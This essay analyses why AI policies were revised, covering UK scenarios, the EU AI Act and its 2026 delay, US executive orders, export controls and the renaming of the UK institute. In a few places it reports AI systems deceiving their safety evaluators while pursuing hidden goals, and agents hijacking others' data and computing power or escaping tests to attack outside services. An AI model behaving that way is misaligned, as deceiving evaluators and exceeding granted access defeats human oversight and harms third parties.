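Take-Off combines two old scenarios about AI systems that people cannot reliably control. In one of them, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company's most powerful system has passed the agreed safety checks, but experts suspect that it may be deceiving them. In Take-Off, the system does have hidden goals. The annex gives an editorial reason for cutting the safety score from 4 to 1. The change was meant to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately and include those of the other old scenario, which already scored 1. The report's evidence chapter cites newer experiments in which AI systems deceived people, but nothing shows how much they influenced the score.

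The other old scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had very high AI capability, open access and low use. In it, open-source developers released powerful agents. Many organisations were slow to adopt the agents, but terrorists began using them to develop biological weapons. Because this scenario was merged into Take-Off, the current set has no scenario with high AI capability and low use, and none that combines an AI capability score above 1 with an access score above 3.

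Removing the scenario with powerful open-weight models was an odd choice, because the Government Office for Science reports that open-weight models currently match the best closed ones after about three months. A department that wants to test a law on powerful open-weight models should therefore use the old scenario.

Unpredictable Advanced AI also partly anticipated the incidents of summer 2026. It described agents that hijacked other people's data and computing power to finish their assigned tasks. It placed these agents in the late 2020s and attributed them to open-source developers, but the real incidents came earlier and from leading companies' own tests.

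The team added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks and opportunities, although it had deliberately left out favourable futures in 2023. No evidence had contradicted its reasons for leaving them out, so the change reflects a new preference about what the scenarios should be used for. The team kept the same method and most of the critical uncertainties, and it again excluded British policy.

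### How the EU AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

In its April 2021 proposal, the European Commission assumed that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and credit scoring. This approach works for a program built to sort job applications, but it works badly for a model that can also write malicious software and help with homework, because the developer doesn't know which of these uses a customer will choose.

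EU member states began discussing general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2022, they agreed on a position that would have applied some of the AI Act's high-risk rules to it. After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect European developers. The compromise of December 2023 gave every general-purpose model some duties and reserved the strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

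The Act kept its original categories of use alongside the new rules. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. Even at the slower doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizon would grow about 78-fold in those 44 months (2<sup>44/7</sup>).

Lawmakers added the rules because of evidence that one model could serve thousands of purposes. They limited the strictest duties to the largest models for other reasons, including a political bargain.

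### The 2026 delay and the new bans

The Act's high-risk rules rested on an administrative assumption as well. Lawmakers expected technical standards and national authorities to be ready by August 2026, and they weren't. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

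| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reason for the delay is credible, because companies can't easily follow unfinished standards. But in July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed the delay, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Late standards and lobbying were both reasons to delay, so it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered more.

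The delay also has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus made other parts of the Act stricter. It gave the AI Office powers of inspection and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable result, users can produce it without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are inadequate. This moves the law away from its original focus on intended use.

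Lawmakers added the ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, and it applies from December, eleven months later. That is quick for European law, and it was possible partly because lawmakers were already negotiating an amending bill.

### Europe's response to the agent incidents

The incidents of 2026 challenged another part of the Act. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission holds that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

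Legal experts are less sure that the AI Office can enforce those duties before release. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but none of these powers clearly applies to an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin wants regulators to specify what they could demand after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

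The duty to report seems to apply more broadly than the power to remove a model. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This implies that the Commission considers at least some testing incidents reportable.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The office had also begun briefing its advisers on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This partly addresses the drafters' complaint that nobody there was following frontier AI. Three civil society groups want the Commission to go further and check developers' claims about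 computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Liability law is another possible response. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims claim compensation, but decided in February 2025 to withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the incidents have renewed calls for such a law, including for harm during testing. Under the existing Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

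On 11 November the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would cover AI shopping agents. According to PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul*, shoppers would decide how freely an agent can spend and would have to approve any purchase that the agent's provider had been paid to suggest. The proposal deals with agents that act for a customer, so it would do little about one that breaks into another company during a test.

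### The American executive order and DeepSeek

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was based on the assumption that the largest training runs would produce the most dangerous models. It required developers to report any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

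No finding about AI explains the timing. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, so R1 can't have been the cause. But R1 did undermine the order's central assumption. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

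6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The main training run for DeepSeek's R1 used a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A government that watched only models above these thresholds would have missed the release that most alarmed Washington. R1 also owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning after the main run, which is another reason not to judge a model by the size of that run.

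The European law partly remedies this by letting the Commission apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold and change the threshold without a new Act. In the United States, the threshold survived in state law. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which still covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but relies mainly on transparency and incident reports. The expert report he had requested influenced the new law, but technology companies had also lobbied hard against the old bill.

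### Export controls and the Action Plan

The United States has limited chip sales to China since October 2022 on the assumption that a shortage of advanced chips will hold back Chinese AI. Critics took DeepSeek's success as proof that the limits had failed or had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first, looser version of the rules. DeepSeek's founder had also said in 2024 that the chip shortage was a bigger problem for the company than money.

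The government then both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits. In May it cancelled a Biden rule that would have required licences for chip sales to much of the world. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume. Officials knew about DeepSeek throughout, so its success can't explain both the April restriction and the July reversal. Nvidia was lobbying for sales and the United States was in trade talks with China, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

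The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 made the change of direction explicit. It treated falling behind China as the main danger and encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. It also kept some of the older threat model, calling for testing advanced models for national security risks and for screening DNA orders, which Biden's order had also promoted.

A smaller change came in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The administration did not return to binding federal rules, but it accepted that leading developers needed outside checks.

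The accord also came five weeks before the midterm elections. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The incidents had helped to make AI an election issue, so their effect on the White House can't be separated from the campaign's.

### A new name for the British institute

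Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The science department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work would not change.

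The government cited no finding that bias was less harmful than officials had thought. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The Government Office for Science gives that refusal as an example of closer alignment with Washington. The Commission dropped its liability proposal the same week. Three decisions in the same direction within a few days suggest a shared political mood, but they don't prove that American pressure caused any of them.

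The change was smaller than the name suggested. In 2026 the institute helped write Take-Off, a scenario about an AI system that escapes human control. The scenario team also renamed its "safety" axis "security" to make its meaning clearer, but the axis still covered both loss of control and misuse.

### Separating evidence from politics

Official explanations are a poor guide to why a policy changed, because few governments admit to changing one to please companies or an ally. The order of events is more useful, since evidence can't have caused a decision that came before it.

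| Revision | Official reason | Other likely influence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| British scenarios, 2026 | AI progress and geopolitics | Wish for a balanced set | Mostly evidence |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Models with many uses | Publicity about ChatGPT; lobbying | Evidence for adding rules, politics for their limits |
| EU delay, 2026 | Late standards and authorities | Company requests for a pause | Cannot be separated |
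| Revocation of Biden's order, 2025 | Burden on innovation | Election promise | Election |
| Chip export changes, 2025 | National security | Nvidia's lobbying; trade talks | Cannot be separated |
| British institute's name, 2025 | Focus on crime and national security | Alignment with Washington | Cannot be separated, but no new evidence cited |
| White House accord, 2026 | Self-regulation by developers | Agent incidents; midterm elections | Cannot be separated |

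Governments with different politics responded to the summer's incidents by moving towards more scrutiny. The Commission demanded information from developers, Australia agreed to consider a legal duty to report, and the White House accepted outside auditors. Because these governments disagree about much of AI policy, their similar responses are fairly good evidence that the incidents mattered. Their disagreements remain, however. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, while Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

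### Two explanations of late revision

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, offers one explanation for why governments revise policies late. Senior politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most policies to specialists, who share a view of the problem and make few changes. Evidence against that view can build up for years without effect because nobody with enough power is paying attention. Then a shock draws in new people with a different view, and policy changes quickly and sometimes too much.

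Governments can also revise policy by learning gradually. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the economist Charles Lindblom described officials who make small changes, see what happens and adjust again. Revisions made this way come late because studies, consultations and drafting all take time.

Revisions driven mainly by attention should be large and follow soon after dramatic events, while those driven mainly by learning should be small, frequent and based on accumulated evidence. The British scenarios fit the learning explanation well, since officials replaced most of the content but kept the method, and no single shock prompted the changes. The ban on sexualised images fits the attention explanation. The rules for general-purpose models fit both, because member states were working on the subject before ChatGPT, but Parliament became much more ambitious once the public had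 used it.

Neither explanation accounts for the EU delay, which came from unfinished preparations and pressure from companies. The revocation of Biden's order fits only if an election counts as a shift of attention. But if every election, scandal and product launch counts as one, almost no case could contradict the theory.

The response to the agent incidents is the best current test of the two accounts. Attention rose sharply within weeks, but by late November the visible results in Europe and the United States were questions, proposals and a voluntary accord. A burst of new law in 2027 would support Baumgartner and Jones. If attention fades and the Commission clarifies its existing powers case by case, the learning account will look stronger.

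These cases can't settle the matter because there are only a few of them, and all are policies that governments did revise. A fair test would include policies that stayed the same after a similar shock. Researchers in the tradition of Baumgartner and Jones have done this for public budgets by measuring thousands of yearly changes. They found many tiny changes and more very large ones than steady adjustment would produce. AI policy is too new for a comparable count.

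### The case for stable rules and for faster change

Every revision disadvantages people who followed the old rule. A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that a competitor could put off spending for 16 months. If companies learn that deadlines move, they have a reason to lobby instead of preparing. The final version of the Omnibus therefore sets fixed dates, although the Commission had proposed linking them to the completion of the standards. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

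Stable rules also produce better evidence, because regulators can't tell whether a reporting duty works if they replace it after six months. And if a government can easily revise its rules after an incident, it can also do so after an election, as happened with the American order.

The argument for faster change is that an outdated rule does more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose that each revision costs companies and regulators C, and that an outdated rule's yearly damage starts at zero and grows by h each year. If the government revises every T years, the average yearly cost is:

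C/T + hT/2

The average yearly cost of revisions and damage is lowest when the interval between revisions is T = √(2C/h), where C is the cost of each revision and h is how much the yearly damage grows each year without one. If a revision costs €200 million and the yearly damage grows by €100 million each year, the best interval is two years. If AI develops so quickly that the damage grows four times as fast, the best interval is one year. Revisions should therefore become more frequent as AI speeds up, but not in proportion, because each one still costs money. The formula assumes that every revision fixes the problem. If half of them respond to lobbying or headlines instead, the government pays for changes that don't reduce the damage, and it should revise less often.

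How disruptive a revision is depends on which part of the policy changes. Redesigning the high-risk categories would affect thousands of companies, while a new training-compute threshold would affect only a few developers. The EU can already change that threshold without renegotiating the whole law, and it leaves many details of safety testing to a code of practice. The duty to prevent serious harm could stay fixed for a decade while officials update the tests and thresholds every year.
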